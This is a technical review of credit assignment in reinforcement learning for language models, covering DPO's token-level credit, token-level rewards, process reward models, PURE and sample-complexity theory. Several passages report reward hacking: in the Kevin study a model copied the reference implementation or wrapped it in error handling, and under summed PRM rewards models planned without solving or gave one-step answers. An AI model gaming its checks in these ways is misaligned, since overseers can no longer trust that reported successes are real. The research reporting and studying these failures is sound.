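
On this measure, the third premise gets weaker as responses get longer. Going from 50 tokens to 20,000 multiplies the noise by 400, and a model would have to be far more certain of its tokens to make up for that. But the calculation overstates the problem for a real network because it treats every position separately. A network shares its parameters across positions, so a habit that helps throughout a response, such as checking each step, is reinforced every time it occurs, and that part of the signal grows with length too. True advantages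 also have to be estimated, and a bad estimate can be worse than none. In the dialogue comparison in *Back to Basics*, the models averaged between 16 and 104 tokens per response, lengths at which uniform credit has the smallest disadvantage.

### Token values inside preference training

A preference between two whole responses can still contain information about their tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such preferences without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The original derivation treats each response as one action, while *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same method token by token.

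They start from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it, and let $Q^*$ and $V^*$ be the values when $\pi^*$ continues, with the penalty included. A standard result gives

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

The value after a token is the token's own reward, plus a term for the reference model, plus the value of the text that results:

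$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

If the reward comes only at the end, $r$ is zero at every earlier token and the right-hand side is the change in value. The log-ratio between the trained model and the reference is therefore that token's credit. It differs from the advantage in the policy gradient because $\pi^*$, rather than the current model, generates the rest of the response.

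Adding these log-ratios over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\right)$$

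Here $w$ marks the preferred response, $l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The derivation shows that a perfectly trained DPO model contains token-level credit, but it doesn't guarantee that actual training finds it. The loss for any one pair depends only on the two sums, so shifting credit between tokens within a response doesn't change the loss. The model can only learn where credit belongs from comparisons among many responses that share some of their content. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

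"From r to Q*" gives one example as evidence that DPO learns to assign credit to individual tokens. The paper trains Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries, then takes a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserts two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios identified the inserted errors and barely changed elsewhere. The paper calls this an encouraging early sign that needs a larger study, which seems right. Searching for responses with a high total probability under the DPO model, keeping five candidates at a time, also raised win rates by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

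### Paying the reward token by token

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, put these log-ratios to work as rewards. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with the following reward at each token:

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

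The second term is the KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from an ordinary reward model, and this score keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a large gain from scoring each token. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. If some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under an ideal model, a learner that sees token scores needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ attempts (when $\xi+1$ is less than $H$). With two tokens, a length of three and $\xi=1$, that is four attempts instead of eight. But the token scores in this proof are the ideal model's own log-probabilities, so the learner is given correct credit for each token instead of having to estimate it. The proof also ignores a language model's ability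 to generalise from one response to similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and tested on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges chat responses. The scores below are win rates corrected for the judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RTO, DPO reward paid at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
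| Same reward, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Same reward, paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO reward at every token, total deducted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |

The first three rows differ only in when the model receives the reward, and earlier rewards work better. In the fourth, the reward at the last token subtracts all the rewards from the DPO model, so the total for the response equals the ordinary reward model's score. This version still outperforms PPO, which suggests that the gain comes from the timing of the rewards and not from DPO assessing responses more accurately. That comparison is less controlled than the others, because the PPO run used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

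In principle, the timing of the rewards should make no difference. If the intermediate rewards depend only on the text so far and the last token's reward subtracts their total, then the expected remaining reward falls by exactly the amount already given, whichever token the model picks next, so the true advantages are unchanged. The timing does change how much of the reward PPO's critic has to predict many tokens ahead, so any gain reflects how poorly the critic was making those predictions.

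Other methods divide up the reward model's score directly. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use two standard explanation techniques, SHAP and LIME, which hide tokens from the reward model and fit a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Each token receives a share of the score according to its estimated effect. The researchers choose how to weight the techniques with a separate search over 25 short training runs.

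On Anthropic's helpfulness data, all nine versions tested did better than a single reward at the end of the response. The single reward won 48.7% of comparisons with the starting model, and the best version won 57.6%. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of preferences, the single reward scored 57.6% and the nine versions ranged from 51.1% to 64.8%, with four scoring below the single reward.

The mixed results may come from how redistribution interacts with PPO. Koo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the total reward does stay the same. But a token's share depends on the whole response, including later text, while PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point onwards. If a late sentence improves the response and some of the improvement is assigned to earlier tokens, the late sentence never gets credit for that part. DPO's log-ratios avoid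 this because each depends only on the text up to that token.

None of this directly contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that a critic trained on end-of-response rewards was not worth having. Zhong and colleagues found that PPO improves when the token-level information comes from a better source. Comparing RTO with a good one-action method such as RLOO would settle the matter for RLHF, but the main RTO results compare it only with PPO and several relatives of DPO.

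### The same view in reasoning training

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning training with GRPO is also a bandit problem. They attribute this to two assumptions, that the state is only the tokens so far and that every token gets an equal share of the credit. Under these assumptions, and without the KL penalty or clipping, GRPO's objective splits into one part that raises the probability of correct responses and another that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, because it amounts to sampling responses, marking them, and training on the correct ones with a positive sign and the incorrect ones with a negative sign.

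In the experiments, this simpler method usually came close to GRPO. On grade-school math word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with it, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. Two other tests showed larger gaps, one in favor of each method. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the word problems and tested on harder competition problems scored 49.4% with the simpler method and 34.0% with GRPO.

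I think the title claims too much. Training that lowers the probability of the model's own wrong answers is a policy gradient, even under another name. More importantly, the first assumption describes the task and allows the value to rise and fall as the model writes, while the second describes GRPO. Comparing two methods that both use uniform credit can't show whether non-uniform credit would do better, and the PPO result on short word problems is only a weak test of that.

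The paper also attributes the growing length of responses during training to uniform credit. The mechanism it describes is real, but it comes specifically from the original GRPO's averaging over each response's tokens, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Without that averaging, credit is still uniform, but every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty regardless of the answer's length.

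Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, adopt the one-action view on purpose, for responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Sequence-Level PPO trains a critic to predict only the chance of solving the prompt, and gives every token the advantage $R-V(s_0)$. It needs just one response per prompt. They compared it with other methods on two DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, averaging five mathematics benchmarks:

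| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| RLOO | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| Sequence-Level PPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Wang and colleagues also report that their method reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. One-action training clearly works on responses far longer than those in *Back to Basics*, although its lead over GRPO is only about a point.

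The Sequence-Level PPO paper's explanation for PPO's weakness doesn't fit its own baseline. The paper attributes the weakness to heavy bias from GAE over thousands of tokens, but its PPO baseline uses $\lambda=1$, which removes that bias. Its plots also show that the critic's estimates for right and wrong solutions overlap until the last few tokens, and such a critic gives most tokens in a response similar credit. The experiment therefore compares one-action training with a critic that had mostly failed to learn token values, and it gives little evidence about how well training with accurate token values would work. Changing the critic's loss function to match Sequence-Level PPO's did not fix PPO's weakness. The paper also describes the variance of its method as independent of length. This holds for the single number $R-V(s_0)$, but the gradient multiplies that number by a sum over every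 token, and the noise in the sum grows with length.

Even one value per prompt was hard to learn. Over 200 prompts, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the model's actual success rate, and the critic still predicted about 0.5 for prompts the model almost never solved. Every token in a failed attempt at such a prompt then gets an advantage of about −0.5, whereas GRPO would give zero if every attempt in the group failed.

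## Sparse rewards and step-by-step supervision

When a model learns little from prompts it almost never solves, researchers usually blame sparse rewards. They use the term for four different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

A reward can arrive long after the decisions that led to it. It can also be zero on nearly every attempt, have only a few possible values, such as pass and fail, or be noisy, so that equally good attempts get different scores. These properties can occur separately. For example, an essay mark out of 100 arrives late, but it is usually above zero and has many possible values, while a scratch card pays out immediately but seldom.

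| Stage | Late? | Rarely positive? | Few possible values? | Noisy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, by up to hundreds of tokens | No, every response gets a score | No | Repeatable, but only approximates human judgement |
| Reasoning training | Yes, often by tens of thousands of tokens | On hard problems | Yes, right or wrong | Slightly, because bad reasoning can reach a right answer |
| Agentic training | Yes, by up to hundreds of turns | On hard tasks | Usually, though some judges give partial credit | Often, because environments and judges vary |

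Delayed reward is the only problem that RLHF, reasoning training and agentic training all share. In RLHF, the better of two poor responses still gets a higher score, so the model can improve from almost any starting point. A reasoning model that fails every attempt at a problem has no difference in scores to learn from. How rare rewards are also depends on the model's ability, so a problem that is too hard to learn from at first can become useful later in training.

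Errors in a noisy reward can be random or systematic. A software test that occasionally fails correct code makes random errors, which average out over many attempts. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors don't average out.

### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

If a model succeeds with probability $p$, one pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

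bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. A success at that rate is very informative, at 6.6 bits, but the other 99 attempts in every 100 provide only 0.014 bits each. The limit does not depend on the length of the response, so 30,000 tokens of reasoning can still earn no more than one bit.

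In RLHF, the reward model is trained on human choices between pairs of responses, each of which carries at most one bit of information. The model pools many of these choices and applies them to new text. Its decimal score can distinguish any two responses, but it computes that score from the text alone, without any new human judgement.

GRPO wastes much of the little information that a rare success provides. With a 1% success rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, and every advantage in the group is then zero. Increasing the group to 64 attempts reduces this probability to about 53%, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 299 attempts. A common response is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and keep sampling until the batch is full of useful groups. This uses computation on the discarded attempts, and the model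 still learns nothing from the hardest problems.

When one attempt in 16 succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each token in that attempt an advantage of +3.75, against −0.25 for tokens in the failures. The large advantage helps if the success is real, but if it is a grading error, GRPO reinforces the error just as strongly.

*Kevin* (2025), a study of models that write GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips), describes an example of this. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation or wrapped it in error-handling code instead of writing a kernel. Because the model rarely produced a correct kernel, these cheats were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages amplified them. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model so that real successes would be more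 common. This model still used a milder shortcut, optimising the easy operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library, until stricter checks gave such answers zero reward.

### Labelling each step

A process reward scores intermediate steps, so feedback doesn't have to come only at the end. It can also help when success is rare, because a failed solution with eight good steps no longer gets the same reward as one with none.

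In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected such scores from people. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since that model had to be wrong about at least one step. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

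The labels cover each solution only up to its first mistake. A ten-step solution has eleven possible results, because the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or there can be no mistake. Finding the first mistake can therefore provide up to about 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for marking the final answer right or wrong.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a process reward model (PRM) to predict the probability that each step of a solution was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. The highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse, and the gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per problem, accuracy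 was 72.9% for the PRM, 63.8% for the model trained on final answers, and 61.3% for majority voting.

Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison at a smaller scale. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. This held even when the large PRM supplied the outcome labels, which then penalised solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

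These experiments tested the PRM as a judge of finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among existing solutions is a less demanding test of a PRM than training, because training can lead the model to produce new text that exploits the PRM's mistakes.

Human labels are expensive, and Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, avoids them by sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This takes a lot of computation. The score estimates $Q$, the expected reward after the step, for whichever model writes the continuations, whereas a human label records whether the step itself is correct. The score is therefore low for a correct step in a hopeless approach and high for a mistake that the model nearly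 always catches.

### Why adding up step scores can backfire

Reinforcement learning usually credits a decision with the sum of the rewards that follow it. When those rewards are estimates of $Q$, the sum overcounts, because each estimate already includes the reward expected from later steps.

Suppose a model must choose between X and Y, and currently picks each half the time. After X, it makes one more choice at random, which leads to a reward of 1 or 0. After Y, it takes one more step that changes nothing, and the expected reward is 0.9. The best plan is X followed by the right second choice, which earns 1. If each step's reward is its $Q$ value, that plan collects 0.5 and then 1, for a total of 1.5. Y collects 0.9 twice, for a total of 1.8, so training on these rewards would teach the model to choose Y.

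Using advantages as step rewards avoids the problem. The starting value is 0.7, so X has an advantage of −0.2 and the right choice after it has +0.5, for a total of +0.3. Y has +0.2 followed by 0. These totals are the true expected rewards minus 0.7, so the best plan has the highest total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. They also construct a case in which using $Q$ instead loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

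Scores for correctness have a similar flaw, because a true but useless step earns a positive score even though its advantage is zero. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show how this affects training. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to score the steps of a model's answers. The table shows one incorrect answer. Its first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six carry out the solution. The last column uses PURE, their alternative to summing.

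| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

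With summing, the model is rewarded for planning and punished for every attempt to solve the problem, including the correct steps 4 and 6. It can therefore raise its reward by planning without solving anything, and Cheng and colleagues found that it learned to do this.

PURE treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit at step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

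In practice, PURE uses a smoother version that replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

and then sums as usual. Low scores get the most weight, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest counts. With $T=1$, as in the table, the first incorrect step gets the largest penalty. Because the credit can't exceed the range of a single score, adding more good steps no longer raises it without limit.

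The weakest-step rule is still coarse. In its exact form, every step up to the weakest gets the same credit, so good planning before an error gets as much blame as the error. The rule also handles recovery differently from the advantage, because the low score for a slip can still determine the result for the whole solution even after the model corrects the slip.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With step scores alone, PURE performed about as well as training on final answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. When the step scores were summed in the ordinary way, training collapsed almost immediately. Their best model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with step scores and with final-answer checks on 10% of the data. It averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

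The models still exploited the PRM, including by giving answers with only one step or none. The answer checker also wrongly marked some long, repetitive responses as correct, and these could ruin a training run within five updates.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeated this kind of training using PURE with two kinds of PRM, one trained on step labels and one trained without them. Exploitation still occurred, but later. On Qwen2.5-7B, it began before training finished with both PRMs, and some runs with the label-trained PRM failed too quickly to evaluate. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model trained with the unsupervised PRM scored 4 points higher on average than the same model trained on correct answers. For the runs that failed early, the paper reports results from the last checkpoint before exploitation began, which requires someone to notice the exploitation in time.

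### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1*, in a section on unsuccessful attempts, gives three reasons why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs after trying them while developing R1. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the model has to be retrained, which complicates the training process.

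The first objection is stronger for long reasoning than for the solutions that Lightman and colleagues studied. They had fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens of free-form text, often switching approaches partway through. A line in an abandoned attempt may be wrong and still useful if it reveals that the approach won't work.

Judging reasoning steps also gets harder as models improve, because a labeller has to follow the reasoning to mark it. A program can sometimes check the final answer to a hard problem in a fraction of a second, even when few people could check the argument.

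The third objection applies to learned judges, not to step rewards in general. A method that samples continuations and checks their final answers with a rule has no trained judge to exploit, although it needs extra computation. DeepSeek also says its failures don't show that PRMs can't work. It found them good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

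### Do step rewards make learning easier in principle?

DeepSeek's success with final answers alone fits a theorem by Jia and colleagues, who argue that outcome supervision needs only polynomially more data than process supervision. They assume that the total reward over $H$ steps is the sum of the step rewards, $R=\sum_h r^*(s_h,a_h)$, and lies between 0 and 1. The learner has a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories and sees only the total reward for each. It searches a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, which includes the true function $r^*$, and picks the function $\hat r$ whose totals best fit the data.

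Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average under the fitted function. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The learner can therefore fill in the missing step rewards and apply any method designed for them. Here $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the probability that the policy $\pi$ reaches that state and chooses that action to the same probability under the policy that collected the data.

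A fitted function can be too high at one step and too low at another and still get a trajectory's total right, but these errors show up when different trajectories pass through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out. The data then contain four combinations, and if two trajectories leave by the same route, the difference between their totals is the difference between their routes in. The only error that can stay hidden is a constant added to every route in and subtracted from every route out, because it doesn't change any total.

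For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Suppose the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, and we use them to evaluate a policy that always makes one particular sequence of choices. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2 if the state records only the step number, but $2^{20}$, about a million, if it records every previous choice, as text does. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that token-level coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories.

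Process supervision also depends on coverage, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but both may require impractical amounts of data when coverage is poor. In practice, it presumably helps a great deal that models can generalise between similar texts.

The theorem also defines a step reward more narrowly than most people who train language models do. If a mathematics problem is marked only on its final answer, the true reward $r^*$ is zero at every step but the last, so step-level data in the theorem's sense would contain exactly the same information as outcome data. A human label or an advantage adds information about whether the solution is on track. The theorem doesn't rule out that this information reduces the amount of data needed.

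Even where the bound's assumptions hold, a polynomial difference can be large. The bound requires data in proportion to $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many trajectories. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find the exact dependence on $H$ for a similar problem in which each step's reward is between 0 and 1. A learner with outcome labels needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ entirely to compressing many rewards into one number, because it appears even on a simple chain of steps with two actions and no randomness in the environment. That factor is 10 for a ten-step solution, but it could be 30,000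 if every token counts as a step.

The gap becomes exponential if a task succeeds only when every step does, so that the reward is a product of step rewards instead of a sum. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. Suppose a combination lock has 20 two-way switches. One attempt would reveal the combination if each switch showed whether it was set correctly. But if the lock shows only whether it opened, their bound requires more than 260,000 random attempts to guarantee even a modest result. This extreme case of rare success doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the lock's reward can be written as the sum they assume only if the state records whether every switch so far is correct. Near the end, random data almost never include a state in which they all are.

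Many agent tasks resemble the lock in that all the tests must pass to earn the reward. But a pretrained model doesn't choose its actions at random, which is why reinforcement learning works on such tasks at all.

Collecting new data during training removes some of these difficulties but not all. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that explores using only total rewards and needs about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards. They also show that outcome rewards can be much harder to learn from even when trajectories are short. In a two-step problem they describe, learning from outcome rewards takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$, the number of parameters in the reward function, while about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards.

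### Step rewards from a teacher

When a model can't solve a problem at all, examples from a stronger model can supply the missing feedback. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split a teacher's solution into numbered steps. The student sees the problem and the teacher's first few steps, reasons in its own words, and writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and the teacher's,

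$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the total length of the passages they share. If the steps are 100 and 80 characters long and share 45, the reward is 0.5. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The student's private reasoning doesn't affect the score, so it can think differently from the teacher.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same step, and these usually get different scores even if none would lead to a correct solution. The reward therefore comes promptly and often, and has many possible values. However, it systematically gives low scores to valid steps that the teacher didn't take or worded differently. Credit is still uniform within each attempt, so the private reasoning and the step that follows it get the same advantage.

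Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions made the model worse, and reinforcement learning on final answers helped only slightly. The step rewards helped substantially more, and following them with training on final answers worked best. That order makes sense because imitation can make correct answers common enough for rewards on final answers to be informative, and training on those rewards can then correct what imitation gets wrong.

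On-policy distillation provides feedback at every token. The student writes a complete response, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for a token is

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

which is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. The teacher can score the whole response in a single pass, without writing any continuations or knowing the right answer. And because the student wrote the text, the feedback covers situations that the student actually gets into, including its own mistakes.

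This reward has the same form as the log-ratios in DPO, so it would be proportional to each token's credit if the teacher were the best possible policy under a KL penalty towards the current student. But a real teacher also differs from the student in ways unrelated to success. Suppose the student chooses between methods A and B equally often, and the teacher chooses A 90% of the time. A gets a reward of +0.59 and B gets −1.61. If the teacher has an equally strong preference between two ways of formatting the answer, the formats get the same two rewards, even though the choice of format doesn't affect the result.

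In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution or the error messages from a failed attempt. No stronger model is necessary. The simplest case to analyse is one where, as in hindsight credit, the extra information is just that the attempt will succeed. If the model used this perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}=\log\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_t)}$$

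The result is positive exactly when the advantage is positive. In the earlier two-method example, where A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, A gets +0.47, B gets −0.92, and the formatting choice gets zero.

A reference solution is more useful than a mere statement that the attempt will succeed, because it shows the model how to succeed, but it also favours one method. The informed model may give low probability to a different method that works just as well. It may also skip checks and exploratory steps because it already has the solution, so training on its judgements could discourage the student from steps it still needs.

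## Long trajectories and learned value functions

Without step labels or a teacher, a single reward is the only feedback for every token in a response. Zhang expects credit assignment to get harder as trajectories become more complex. In his example, a wrong tool call at the third turn of a long task gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. But the number of decisions that matter doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

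### Tokens and decisions

Most tokens hardly involve a choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with entropy,

$$H_t=-\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of vocabulary item $j$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when it chooses between two equally likely ones.

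"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" measured token entropy in more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the uncertainty of a coin toss. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that redirect an argument or introduce an assumption, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

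Low entropy limits how much credit a position can receive on average. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, the squared advantage at that position averages at most 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, even if the alternatives would ruin the answer. For the choice between methods A and B in the earlier example, the average is 0.09. A wrong token at a near-certain position can still have a large negative advantage, but it is rarely sampled.

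However, high entropy doesn't make a decision important. A choice between two equally good formats can be as uncertain as a coin toss, but both options have an advantage of zero. A 20,000-token response might therefore contain about 4,000 real choices, many of which affect only the wording. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly found that most solution steps barely change the chance of success.

Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Their baseline was DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

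| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. In a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, training on the high-entropy tokens also worked better, but both versions scored so low that the researchers consider this result less convincing.

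These results show that training can ignore most tokens, which is consistent with the limit on credit at low-entropy positions. But they aren't evidence that the method finds the important decisions among the tokens it keeps, since those in the same response all get the same advantage. The researchers suggest that the gains on larger models come from exploration, because training on the top 20% of tokens kept the models' overall entropy higher than training on all tokens.

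### Does noise grow with length?

With a pass-or-fail reward, the squared advantages over a trajectory add up to at most 0.25 on average. If 100 decisions matter equally, each therefore has a typical advantage of at most 0.05, and less if the environment is also random.

Uniform credit still gives each of these decisions about +0.5 or −0.5. Averaging over $n$ trajectories leaves a random error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the error only falls to the size of the advantage after 100 trajectories. If one decision alone determined the result, its advantage would be +0.5 or −0.5, and a single trajectory would be enough. By this measure, learning 100 equally important decisions takes 100 times as many trajectories as learning one.

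The same multiplier doesn't apply when most of the decisions are irrelevant. Suppose we add 99 formatting choices to the choice between methods A and B. Each formatting choice has two equally likely options and no effect on the result, and every choice has its own parameter. The estimate for the choice of method depends only on how rewards after A compare with rewards after B, so the formatting choices don't make it less accurate.

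The formatting choices do make the whole update noisier. If each choice has one parameter, its log odds, then the average update after 100 trajectories has a useful component of 0.15 and 99 random components of about 0.025 each, one for each formatting choice. The random components have a combined length of about 0.25, so the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is about 0.5. With 9,999 formatting choices, the cosine falls to 0.06.

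Training limits the size of each step, and random movement in the parameters uses up most of that limit. A neural network also shares its parameters between decisions, so a random push on a formatting choice can change which method the model chooses.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe this effect with a quantity called the noise scale, $\nu$, which is the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory divided by the squared length of its mean. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

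$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine that remains when the batch is so large that the noise has averaged out. It equals 1 for an unbiased method. In the formatting example, $\nu$ is about 280 with 99 irrelevant choices and about 28,000 with 9,999, so the batch has to grow in proportion to keep the same accuracy.

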